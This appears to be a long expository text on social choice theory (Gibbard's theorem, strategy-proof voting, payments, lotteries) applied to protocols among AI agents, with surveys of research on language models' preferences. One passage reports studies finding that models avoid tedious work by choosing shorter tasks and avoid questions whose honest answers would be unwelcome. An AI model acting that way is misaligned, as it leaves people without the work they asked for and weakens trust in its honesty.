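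If the US Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the president could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. In some American colonies, an assembly passed bills that the English king could veto. Neither could make a law alone, so there was no dictator, but both were responsible for any bill that became law because either could have stopped it.

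Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure in which responsibility is never diffuse must be an elected dictatorship. In an elected dictatorship, however the agents act, they reach a point where one of them can force any possible outcome. The kingmaker protocol is an example if agent 1 chooses the king and the king then names a format. No agent is a dictator at the start. Only the king is responsible for the result, because agent 1 can't rule out any format by its choice of king.

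The proof represents the procedure as a tree of moves and simplifies it without changing what any agent can achieve, for example by merging successive moves by the same agent. Suppose agent A chooses between two branches, and outcome y is possible in only one of them. If A picks the branch that allows y, and another agent, B, later chooses y in the final move, both are responsible, because A could have taken the other branch and B could have chosen something else. Naumov and Tao show that the simplified tree always contains such an agent B if an outcome is missing from one branch. A procedure without diffuse responsibility must therefore keep every outcome available in every branch until the last move, and the agent that makes that move is a dictator at that point.

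With only two agents, the procedure must be a dictatorship. Every path leads to a point where one agent can force any outcome, so we can treat the procedure as a game won by the first agent to gain that power. In a finite game of this kind, with one winner and one loser, one of the players has a winning strategy. That agent can therefore force any outcome from the start.

The converse of the theorem is false. Congress is a dictator in this model because it can either reject a bill or pass it and override any veto, yet responsibility for a failed bill can still be diffuse. The theorem also doesn't cover simultaneous votes. A majority vote by secret ballot has no dictator and never makes responsibility diffuse, but only because nobody is responsible, since no single voter has a strategy that guarantees a different result.

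Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, say there is a responsibility gap when no single agent could have prevented the outcome. They show that a yes-or-no procedure has no gap exactly when it is an elected dictatorship, provided that the agents know all the earlier moves. The equivalence fails with three outcomes. Suppose agent 1 can either adopt x or let agent 2 choose between y and z. Agent 1 could have prevented any of the three outcomes, so there is never a gap, but the procedure is not an elected dictatorship because neither agent can ever choose freely among all three.

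These theorems concern what agents can do, not what they want, so they don't imply that anyone will follow the designer's instructions.

### Agents made of sub-agents

An agent may itself be a coalition of sub-agents with different goals. In 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed that such coalitions are incentive-compatible decision procedures, meaning that each member does best by following the procedure. He had described the approach in an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, where he acknowledged that it is speculative to assume sub-agents understand their own situation.

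The standard alternative is for a coalition to maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Ngo objects that this leaves little room for fairness. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. A coalition that maximises a weighted sum gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every division of the cake gives the same sum, so the coalition has no preference between them. The members also have reason to lie about their utilities.

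Ngo suggests several simple procedures that a coalition might use instead:

- Give each sub-agent sole control over one type of decision.
- Pick a sub-agent at random for each decision.
- Let the sub-agents vote between two options.
- Let one sub-agent choose which other sub-agent will decide.
- Use different procedures for different types of decision.

The results above show when most of these methods are safe. If each sub-agent handles its own type of decision, the method is voting by committees with one member per committee, so honesty is a dominant strategy if preferences are separable. A single vote between two options is safe, but a series of such votes may not be. If one sub-agent chooses who decides, the method is the kingmaker protocol, and that sub-agent generally has no dominant strategy. Combining different procedures creates the same risk as holding a series of two-option votes.

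Ngo also gives the example of dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. This guarantees each of them at least half the cake by their own valuation, but the cutter can sometimes get more by cutting dishonestly. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and she knows that Bob cares only about chocolate. She can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other, instead of making two pieces of equal value to her. Bob takes the first piece, and Alice gets almost three quarters of the cake's value to her.

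Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a doctoral student in computer science, objects that Ngo's definition is "vacuous in the forward direction, and false in the reverse". The forward direction is vacuous because of the revelation principle, which extends the construction in Gibbard's proof to other kinds of equilibrium. A new procedure can take the members' preferences as input and carry out their equilibrium strategies for them, which makes truth-telling an equilibrium. Any coalition can therefore count as incentive-compatible if we treat its members' strategic behaviour as part of the procedure. Sudhir would instead define a coalitional agent by whether its decisions are Pareto efficient, and treat internal friction, such as the difficulty of reaching agreements, as making it less of an agent.

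The strength of this objection depends on the kind of equilibrium. The revelation principle can't create dominant strategies where none exist. It also requires each member's strategy to depend only on that member's own preferences. In the two-round vote, a procedure might collect the companies' rankings and vote on their behalf, taking the second round into account. With the rankings in the table, it would choose y, which agent 3 ranks last. Agent 3 could get x, its second choice, by reporting x > z > y instead of its true ranking.

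Ngo's definition is far from vacuous if "incentive-compatible" means that honesty is a dominant strategy, because Gibbard's theorem would then apply to coalitions that choose among three or more options without using chance. Requiring only a weaker kind of equilibrium avoids the theorem, but it makes the definition easier to satisfy and strengthens Sudhir's objection.

### When pooling benefits every member

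A coalition's members may also ask whether they are better off together than alone. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each sub-agent i by a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, which describes both what it expects and what it favours. Its welfare from outcome o is log Pᵢ(o). Given positive weights βᵢ that add up to 1, two common ways to combine the distributions are

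linear pool: P(o) = Σᵢ βᵢPᵢ(o)

logarithmic pool: P(o) = (1/Z) Πᵢ Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A linear pool averages the members' probabilities, while a logarithmic pool multiplies them after raising each to the power of its weight. Adding up sub-agents' scores for each outcome before converting the total into probabilities, as the final layer of a neural network can do, amounts to logarithmic pooling.

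A member benefits if its expected welfare is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. Suppose two sub-agents with equal weight both strongly favour x but disagree about y and z.

| | x | y | z | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent 1 alone | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.375 |
| Sub-agent 2 alone | 90% | 2% | 8% | −0.375 |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 for each |
| Logarithmic pool | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 for each |

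Both members lose under the linear pool and gain under the logarithmic one, which gives more weight to the outcome they both favour. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit one member without harming another. They compare it to letting a randomly chosen member decide, which can be bad for the others. Another way to see this is through entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Member i's gain is

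H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ),

where H is entropy and KL measures how far the pool differs from the member's distribution and is never negative. A linear pool is at least as uncertain as its members are on average, so the weighted average of their gains can't be positive.

With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't benefit both members either. The pooled probability of x lies between the members' probabilities. The member that gives x the lower probability therefore gains only if it thinks x is more likely than not, and the other member gains only if it thinks x is less likely than not. These conditions can't both hold, because the first member would then give x the higher probability. Strategy-proof voting, by contrast, is easier with two outcomes than with more.

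With three or more outcomes, mutual benefit is possible but not guaranteed. Lee and colleagues show that in some groups, no choice of weights lets every member benefit from logarithmic pooling. They also show that a member can benefit from joining a group while one of that member's own sub-agents loses.

These results concern members' welfare, not whether a member could gain by misreporting, because the model assumes that the pool uses each member's true distribution. In the example, both members benefit from honest pooling, but each could do better by exaggerating. If sub-agent 1 claimed to give x a probability of 99%, y 0.8% and z 0.2%, the logarithmic pool would give x a probability of 97.4%, and sub-agent 1's expected welfare, measured by its true distribution, would rise from −0.360 to −0.187.

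## The assumption about preferences

Gibbard's theorem covers protocols that must work whatever rankings the agents have. A designer who knows that some rankings can't occur may be able to give every agent a dominant strategy without creating a dictator, just as single-crossing preferences made safe implementation possible. But the designer must be able to rule out the right rankings, because even a small set of possible rankings can force dictatorship.

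### How few rankings are enough

Aswal, Chatterji and Sen (1999), in *Dictatorial Domains*, call two outcomes connected if one possible ranking puts them first and second and another puts them second and first. A set of rankings is linked if we can list the outcomes so that the second is connected to the first and each later one is connected to at least two before it. Suppose there are at least three outcomes, each agent may have any ranking in a linked set, and the function picks an outcome whenever all the agents rank it first. Aswal and colleagues prove that if the function is strategy-proof, it has a dictator.

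The proof uses option sets, like the earlier proof for three outcomes, but needs only rankings with particular first and second places. The first three outcomes in the list are all connected to one another, which supplies every ranking the earlier proof used. Each later outcome then enters the dictator's option set through its two connections.

A linked set can be very small. With M outcomes, we can connect the first two to each other and every later outcome to both of them. This makes 2M − 3 connections, and each needs two rankings, so the set has 4M − 6 rankings. For ten formats, a linked set with 34 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings is enough to force dictatorship. Pramanik (2015) shows that a weaker kind of connection also suffices.

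With three formats, 4M − 6 is six, so the construction uses every ranking, and excluding even one lets the designer avoid dictatorship. Suppose no company has the ranking x > z > y, so any company that ranks x first ranks y second. Agent 1 names a format. If it names y or z, that format wins. If it names x, agent 2 chooses between x and y. Agent 1 misses its favourite only when that is x and agent 2 prefers y. It then gets its second choice, and no other report would get it x. Agent 2 does best by choosing whichever of the two it prefers. The rule is therefore strategy-proof and has no dictator, but agent 1 always gets its first or second choice and agent 3 has no say. *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains* (2022) calls this kind of rule almost a dictatorship.

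A restriction on preferences that works can also stop working when an outcome becomes unavailable. Separate votes on encryption and compression are strategy-proof if preferences are separable. Now suppose the software can't support both features at once, which leaves encryption only, compression only and neither. The eight separable rankings of the four original outcomes produce all six rankings of these three. For example, a company that wanted both features may now rank either one first. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem therefore applies again. Aswal and colleagues prove that the same happens with two or more features if just one combination is impossible.

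### Outcomes on a line

The best-known useful restriction applies when the outcomes lie on a line. An agent's preferences are single-peaked if it has a favourite point, its peak, and likes outcomes less the further they are from it on either side. Suppose three agents have to agree on how many seconds to wait before retrying a failed request, and their peaks are 2, 5 and 9. Each agent reports its peak, and the protocol adopts the median, 5.

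The agent with peak 5 already gets its preferred result, so it can't gain by misreporting. The agent with peak 9 can report any number above 5 without changing the result, but a report below 5 moves the median further from 9. Similarly, the agent with peak 2 can only leave the median at 5 or raise it. In general, an agent can get any point between the other two reports, but nothing outside that interval. An honest report gives it the point in the interval nearest its peak, so honesty is a dominant strategy. No agent is a dictator, because the other two can determine the result by reporting the same number.

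Taking the mean instead would fail. The mean of 2, 5 and 9 is about 5.3, and the agent with peak 9 could raise it to 9 by reporting 20.

Single-peaked preferences aren't linked. A linked set needs three outcomes that are all connected to one another. With single-peaked preferences, only neighbouring outcomes on the line can be an agent's top two, so the outer two of any three outcomes are never connected.

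We can apply this to the format vote if the formats run from the simplest, x, to the most elaborate, z, and no company ranks y last. Four of the six rankings remain, including x > y > z, y > z > x and z > y > x, which gave agent 3 a reason to lie under the original rule. The median favourite among these three is y, so agent 3 now gets y by voting honestly, whereas before it had to lie. The restriction alone isn't enough, because an agent with one of these rankings can still gain by lying under plurality voting. The designer also has to choose a rule that makes use of the restriction.

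Agents also have to recognise that honesty is best. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, study a stricter condition introduced by Shengwu Li. A strategy is obviously dominant if, whenever the agent has to act, the worst result it could get by following the strategy is at least as good as the best it could get by departing from it. The median rule fails this test. If the agent with peak 2 is honest, the others might both report 9, and the result would be 9. If it reports 3 instead, the others might both report 2, and it would get its favourite. Bade and Gonczarowski show that the Pareto optimal rules that pass are close to dictatorship, with one agent choosing freely from a central range but needing other agents' approval for anything more extreme.

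### Payments

Preferences are also restricted when agents care only about their own share. Suppose three agents choose one server each, in a fixed order. Picking the best server still available is a dominant strategy for all of them. The first agent always gets its favourite server, but it isn't a dictator, because it can't decide who gets which of the other two. Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply because no agent cares what the others get.

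Auctions add payments to the outcome. In a second-price auction where three bidders value the item at 10, 7 and 4 and bid honestly, the first bidder wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Any other bid above 7 would give it the same result, and a bid below 7 would lose the item. The second bidder would have to bid more than 10 to win, and would then pay 10 for an item it values at 7. The third would lose 6 in the same way. Honest bidding is dominant because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays.

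Payments also help when all the agents must share one outcome, as in the format vote. Suppose preferences are quasilinear, meaning that an agent's utility is the value of the outcome to it minus what it pays. The companies have the same rankings as before, with these values:

| Company | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 4 | 11 | 9 |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism adopts the format with the highest total reported value, y, and charges each company for the loss its participation causes the others. Without company 1, z would have won, and the other two would have got a value of 9 instead of the 8 they get from y. Company 1 therefore pays 1. The other two pay nothing, because y would still have won if either one had been absent.

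Company 3 would rather have z. It could get z by claiming to value it at 9, but this would reduce the others' total value from 7 to 3, so company 3 would have to pay 4. Its utility would then be 6 − 4 = 2, compared with 4 if it were honest. Under this mechanism, a company's utility is its own true value for the chosen format plus the values the others report, minus an amount it can't influence. The protocol maximises that total when the company reports its own values honestly, so the company does best by being honest, whether or not the others are.

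The economist Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that payments don't allow every rule. If there are at least three outcomes and the agents can have any values for them, a rule can make honesty dominant only if it picks the outcome x that maximises

c(x) + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(x).

Here vᵢ(x) is agent i's value for x, and the weights wᵢ are fixed in advance, with none negative and at least one positive. The designer can favour some outcomes through the constants c(x). For instance, if x is the format already in use, a bonus of 8 would raise its score to 12 and keep it in place. Putting all the weight on one agent gives a dictatorship, but the designer can now give everyone weight. Some reasonable goals are still impossible. For example, no payments can make honesty dominant under a rule that always picks the format that is best for the worst-off company.

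Payments influence an AI agent only if it, or the owner whose interests it serves, values the currency. Suppose company 3 tells its agent to secure z and doesn't mention cost. The agent then has good reason to report a value of 9, and the company pays 4 for an improvement worth 2. The agent must also price outcomes consistently. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether language models that read a person's description of their preferences make judgments that fit a single quasilinear dollar utility, and finds that they often don't.

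### Agents with the same goal

The conflict disappears if the three agents are copies of one model and all work for the same company, because they then share one ranking. Only six of the 216 combinations of rankings can occur. If all three vote for their shared favourite, it wins, and no agent prefers another outcome. Honest voting is therefore an ex post equilibrium without a dictator.

As in the original vote, honesty isn't always a dominant strategy, and a unanimous vote for the worst format is still an equilibrium, though the copies have no reason to coordinate on it.

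Agents can run on the same model and still have opposing goals. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) imagines two self-driving cars of the same make that meet on the road, each representing its owner. Driving aggressively is better for each car whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both drove defensively than if both drove aggressively. Both cars have the same instruction, "Do what is best for your owner", but they rank the outcomes differently because they have different owners.

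Conitzer adds that it may still make sense for each car to drive defensively, because the other runs the same algorithm and is sure to do the same. If so, the problem changes for a reason unrelated to preferences, because neither car can deviate unilaterally if their decisions always match.

Copies may also differ in preferences that nobody specified. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices that five models made during tasks such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. Changing the task shifted the models' preferences far more than rewording the question did. Two copies with different jobs may therefore fill the same gap in their instructions differently.

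### Caring about more than the outcome

The theorems assume that agents care only about which outcome the protocol produces. If they also slightly prefer honesty, they tell the truth whenever lying wouldn't get them a better outcome. Under the rule that ignores one dissenter, it is then no longer an equilibrium for all three agents to tell the same lie, because any one of them can switch to the truth without changing the outcome, and prefers to. But if two agents both prefer the outcome of a lie, they can still tell it in equilibrium while the third is honest.

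A slight preference for honesty doesn't provide dominant strategies, because an agent will still lie to get a better outcome. Its aversion to lying has to outweigh the gain. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) explores this possibility for a robot that serves several people. The robot watches each person perform a task, infers what they want, and then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. Because the robot's behaviour depends on all the demonstrations, a person may gain by exaggerating. If people care much less about the demonstration than about what the robot does later, Gibbard's theorem applies. A deterministic robot can then give everyone a dominant strategy only by obeying a dictator or by limiting itself to two courses of action.

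In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) reject the two usual ways to avoid the impossibility result, which are to assume single-peaked preferences or to use payments. Preferences in real tasks often have several peaks, and the robot and its users don't exchange money. The designer also can't count on misleading the robot being too hard to work out, because for one common learning method a person can quickly compute the best misleading demonstration.

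The follow-up instead proposes "collegial" mechanisms, in which the demonstration is real work that matters to the person doing it. A person's total reward is β times the reward from their own work plus the reward from the robot's later behaviour.

In the format vote, for example, suppose each company first uses the format it votes for in a pilot project, and a random draw breaks three-way ties. One company values z at 0.5, y at 0.4 and x at 0.1, while one of the others votes for x and the other for y. If only the final format matters, voting honestly is worth 1/3 on average and voting for y is worth 0.4, so the company should lie. If the pilot matters as much as the final result (β = 1), voting honestly is worth 0.5 + 1/3 ≈ 0.83 and voting for y is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so it should be honest. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that under these rules, with each voter's values adding up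 to 1, the manipulable share of possible values falls from a third to a ninth when β rises from 0 to 1.

Fickinger and colleagues argue that, if β is large enough, everyone has a dominant strategy under any mechanism. If rewards are whole numbers, doing one's own work less than perfectly lowers a person's reward by at least β. If the robot's later behaviour can't be worth more than M, then no one can gain by misleading it when β > M. They define M as the largest reward from a single step, but the argument needs M to cover the robot's whole performance. Even then, a person with two equally good ways of working might choose between them strategically.

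The paper contrasts this with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 that learned from users' messages. Pranksters taught it racist remarks in less than a day, and their messages had no consequences for their own work. A protocol for AI agents could learn their owners' preferences from the work the agents already do. This would protect routine decisions better than rare, high-stakes ones, where the joint outcome matters far more than any one agent's work.

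### Preferences that developers choose

Economists usually take preferences as given. Conitzer points out that AI developers can't, because they have to decide what their systems will pursue. In principle, a developer could train every agent to have single-peaked preferences or a strong taste for honesty.

Some experiments suggest that this kind of training can be precise. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between investments with different returns and risks. They then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards two target levels of risk aversion. On choices it hadn't seen in training, its measured risk aversion was 13% below the first target and about 1% above the second. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, trained a model to reflect the values of a citizen assembly, and its political bias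 fell in new scenarios too.

But models also have preferences that nobody seems to have chosen. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose between tasks and then made them do the task they picked. The models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, and they avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Developers have little reason to train for either preference, since many customers want AI to do tedious work.

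Even complete control over a model's own preferences might not help the designer of a protocol much, because agents also take goals from their owners. One company may tell its agent to secure x, and another may tell a copy of the same model to secure z. The designer may therefore have to allow for almost any ranking. This is an inference from how companies use agents, not an experimental result. The theorem on linked domains makes it more worrying, because the impossibility can hold even if owners don't produce every possible ranking. With ten outcomes, 34 rankings can be enough. The designer is in a better position when the task limits what owners can want, as it may when they are choosing a time limit.

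Choosing the agents' preferences can also recreate the original problem. Conitzer suggests that developers may want to ask many stakeholders what an AI system should pursue and then combine their answers, which he recognises as a social choice problem. Stakeholders who expect the answers to determine the system's behaviour may have reason to misreport their preferences.

### How coherent models' preferences are

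A ranking has to be complete, meaning the agent can compare any two outcomes, and transitive, meaning that if the agent prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models on pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world. More capable models gave more decisive answers and had fewer cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

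Later studies mostly confirm that capable models rarely have cyclic preferences. Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models when the models chose which question to answer. When the models chose between workplace tasks, the evidence for this trend largely disappeared once the researchers excluded those that strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed. The models Buchanan and Foster tested scored between 0.86 and 1 on an index of transitivity, where 1 is perfect. However, adding a third investment that was clearly worse than another option often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

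A model may lack a single ranking even if its choices rarely form cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items. In one task, a runaway car had to hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and task, random noise around one ranking couldn't explain the choices. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better, as if the model drew one ranking each time it answered.

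Completeness is harder to establish, because most of these experiments force the model to pick an option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed neutral answers in realistic scenarios, and many models consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference". A forced choice can therefore make a model seem to have a preference where it has none.

The clearest problem is that preferences can be unstable. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiments, the models' broad priorities held when the task changed, but the rate at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) finds that describing the same risks as gains rather than losses changes the choices of all seven models tested.

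### What incoherence does to the proofs

If preferences are incomplete, an option set may have no best outcome, so the first step of the proof fails. Incomplete preferences can also leave an agent with fewer ways to gain by lying. Suppose each format agent prefers its favourite to the other two formats but can't compare those two. In the original vote, voting for another format never makes an agent's favourite win when an honest vote wouldn't. At most, it changes which of the other two wins, which the agent doesn't regard as an improvement. So no agent gains by lying, and the rule still has no dictator. But if the agents choose consistently between those two formats whenever they have to, they act on complete rankings and the theorem applies again.

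Cycles cause more trouble because they can leave even a dictator without a satisfactory choice. Suppose agent 1 can name any format and prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If it names x, it would rather have named z. Similarly, it would rather have named y if it names z, and x if it names y, so the protocol has no equilibrium. The step from two agents to three also fails, because it treats a joint lie as two successive lies. With transitive preferences, if neither lie makes an agent better off, the two together don't either, but an agent with a cycle may prefer the final outcome to the first.

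If an agent's preferences are unstable, it is unclear what an honest report is. Strategy-proofness compares outcomes using one true ranking, but an agent may rank x first when it fills in a form and z first when it negotiates. If the agent keeps the same ranking throughout the protocol, the theorem still applies, and the designer has to allow for every ranking that the context might produce. If the ranking changes between rounds, the agent may have reason to abandon its earlier plan.

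A designer can exploit incoherence only if they know the agents don't have coherent rankings. If the protocol must also work for agents with coherent rankings, and those agents' possible rankings form a linked set, it still needs a dictator to give them all dominant strategies.

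## The assumptions about outcomes and actions

A designer who can't narrow the agents' preferences can still change what the protocol produces or what the agents can do. Gibbard's theorem applies only when there are at least three possible outcomes and every combination of strategies leads to exactly one of them, so it doesn't cover votes between two options, lotteries or protocols that return several winners. The theorem holds for any set of strategies, but a proof that a particular protocol is safe covers only the strategies in the designer's model, and real agents may have others.

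### Two outcomes

A majority vote among three agents between formats x and y has no dictator, and honest voting is a dominant strategy. An agent's vote matters only when the other two disagree, and then the agent gets the format it votes for. The designer could also require unanimity for y or give some agents more votes. With two outcomes, a rule is strategy-proof as long as an extra vote for an outcome never makes that outcome lose.

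Groups can't gain by lying either. If x wins and every member of a group prefers y, they have all already voted for y, so changing their votes could only help x.

With an even number of agents, the designer has to favour some agent or some option. Endriss (2020) points out in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* that no rule for two voters and two options can always pick one winner while treating both voters and both options alike. Suppose x wins when agent 1 votes for x and agent 2 votes for y. If they swap votes, treating the agents alike means that x still wins, but treating the options alike means that y wins.

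A bigger limitation is that something has to reduce the options to two. Suppose agent 1 chooses which of the three formats to leave out, and then all three agents vote on the other two. Any of the three formats can now win, and no agent can force its choice, so by Gibbard's theorem some agent has no dominant strategy for some ranking of the formats.

### Lotteries over outcomes

Chance can pick the two options instead. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studies "decision schemes", which turn the agents' rankings into a probability for each outcome. An agent manipulates a scheme if a false ranking raises its expected utility. A scheme is strategy-proof if this never happens, whatever utilities lie behind the agent's true ranking. Gibbard gives three examples:

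1. Draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice. This is random dictatorship.
2. Draw two outcomes at random and choose between them by majority vote.
3. Toss a coin to decide which of these two methods to use.

Under random dictatorship, an agent's ballot has no effect unless the draw picks it, and then the agent gets its favourite by being honest. Under the second scheme, the agent faces an ordinary vote between two outcomes. If the three companies have the rankings x > y > z, y > z > x and z > y > x, the schemes give these probabilities:

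| Scheme | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Random pair | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Coin toss between them | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Gibbard proves that every strategy-proof scheme is a probability mixture of schemes that are each either "unilateral", meaning that only one agent's ballot has any effect, or "duple", meaning that only two outcomes can ever win.

The proof begins with an agent swapping two neighbouring outcomes in its ranking. A scheme is strategy-proof exactly when every such swap changes only those two outcomes' probabilities and never makes the outcome that moves up less likely. If a swap changed the probability of a third outcome, it would change the total probability of some group of outcomes at the top of the ranking. An agent that valued those outcomes almost equally, and everything else at almost nothing, would then gain by making the swap or by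 undoing it. Conversely, an agent can turn its true ranking into any false one by a series of swaps, each lifting a worse outcome above a better one. Under the two conditions, each swap can only move probability from the better outcome to the worse one, so the agent can't gain by reporting the false ranking.

This is why breaking ties at random doesn't prevent manipulation of the format vote. With the rankings above, the honest votes all differ, so each format has a one-third chance of winning. If agent 3 swaps z and y in its reported ranking, y wins for certain. The probability of x falls from 1/3 to 0, although agent 3 hasn't moved x. If x is worth 0 to agent 3, it gains from the swap whenever y is worth more than half as much to it as z.

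The theorem also gives a new proof of the result for rules without chance. If every probability is 0 or 1, all the parts of the mixture must be identical, so the rule itself is unilateral or duple.

Choosing between a random pair of outcomes can produce one that every agent ranks below another. If all three companies rank x > y > z, the draw leaves out x one time in three, and y wins. Gibbard shows that if there are at least three outcomes and the result must always be Pareto optimal, the only strategy-proof schemes are mixtures of dictatorships. Duple schemes are ruled out because all the agents may prefer a third outcome to the two available. A unilateral scheme must choose the favourite of the one agent who affects the result, because the others may share that agent's ranking. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) notes that, among these mixtures,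 only the one that gives each agent an equal chance of being the dictator treats all agents alike.

### The dictator after the draw

Random dictatorship has no dictator before the draw, but afterwards a single agent decides. If one of three agents malfunctions, then one time in three it gets whatever format it names, even if everyone else ranks that format last. The lottery therefore doesn't protect a designer who can't accept that format after a deviation. The agents also need a draw that none of them can influence, a problem that the randomised consensus protocols also had to solve.

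The draw can also ignore an obvious compromise. Suppose the companies value the formats as follows:

| Company | x | y | z | Expected value of the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 2/3 |

Every company would rather have y for certain than take part in the draw, but y can't win because no company ranks it first. Gibbard uses preferences like these to prove that if a strategy-proof scheme never produces a lottery that all the agents would exchange for another, it must have an ordinary dictator.

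Reducing the role of chance doesn't help much. Barberà (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proves that such a mechanism must be either manipulable or dictatorial if it respects unanimous preferences. Gibbard considers mixtures of unilateral and duple schemes "grossly defective" for community decisions. This objection seems weaker for many small decisions, because each company would get its way about 100 times over 300 choices of format. It applies fully when the agents make a single decision that they can't reverse.

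Gibbard's theorem assumes that agents are never indifferent. If indifference is allowed, a designer could let agent 1 choose and let agent 2 break any ties among agent 1's favourites. This scheme is strategy-proof but isn't a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes, since both agents' ballots matter. Agent 1 still dictates the outcome whenever it has a single favourite. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, work by Hylland and by Nandeibam shows that the only reasonable strategy-proof schemes with indifference are weak random dictatorships. Collecting something other than rankings doesn't easily avoid the problem either, because later theorems by Gibbard and Hylland extend the result for game forms to processes that involve chance, according to Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem*.

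### Several winners

A protocol could instead return every tied winner and leave the final choice for later. We then need to know how agents compare sets of outcomes before we can define manipulation. Endriss describes two simple types of agent. Optimists compare sets by their best member, and pessimists compare them by their worst.

Suppose the format vote has no tie-break, so one vote each for x, y and z returns all three formats. If agent 3 ranks them z > y > x and votes for y instead of z, the only winner is y. A pessimist gains from this because the worst winner is now y instead of x, but an optimist loses because the best winner is now y instead of z.

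The Duggan-Schwartz theorem covers rules with at least three outcomes, each of which is the only winner for some combination of rankings. If neither optimists nor pessimists can gain by lying, the rule has a weak dictator, an agent whose favourite is always among the winners. *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs* (Duggan and Schwartz, 2000) allows agents to have almost any beliefs about how ties will be broken. *Two statements of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem* (Ianovski, 2016) shows that the 2000 theorem is equivalent to Alan Taylor's 2002 version, which uses optimists and pessimists.

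In the original version, each agent gives some probability to both the best and the worst member of any winning set. If an optimist can gain by lying, such an agent could too, because it could value the better outcome enough to make the lie worthwhile, however unlikely that outcome is. A similar argument covers pessimists. Conversely, if an agent gives the best and worst members a probability of one half each, it can gain by lying only if one of them improves, so an optimist or a pessimist would gain too.

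A weak dictator can have much less power than an ordinary one. For example, a protocol could return every format that at least one company ranks first. All three agents are then weak dictators, the protocol treats them alike, and neither optimists nor pessimists can gain by lying.

But the companies need a single format, and the method for choosing it can make manipulation worthwhile again. Suppose the protocol gives each format in the set an equal chance. Agents 1 and 2 rank x first and agent 3 ranks z first, so if all three are honest, x and z each have a probability of one half. If agent 1 values x at 1, y at 0.9 and z at 0, its expected value from honesty is 0.5. Naming y instead adds y to the set and raises that value to (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.63. The designer can remove this incentive by weighting each format by the number of agents that name it, but the protocol is then a random dictatorship.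 Gibbard argues for this reason that studying manipulation with ties makes no sense without considering how the protocol breaks them.

Agents sometimes need more than one winner, such as two formats to support. The Duggan-Schwartz theorem doesn't apply to a rule that must always pick two, because no outcome ever wins alone. Ianovski and Wilson (2016), in *Manipulability of consular election rules*, prove that strategy-proofness still implies a dictator in this case, unless the rule combines two separate social choice functions that each supply one winner. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) considers rules that assign probabilities to sets of winners, and finds that the unanimous and strategy-proof ones are again random dictatorships.

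### Moves missing from the model

Gibbard's 1973 theorem applies to every game form, so a designer can't avoid it by adding moves. Positive results are less robust, because a strategy that is dominant in the designer's model may not be dominant once the agents can do something the model leaves out.

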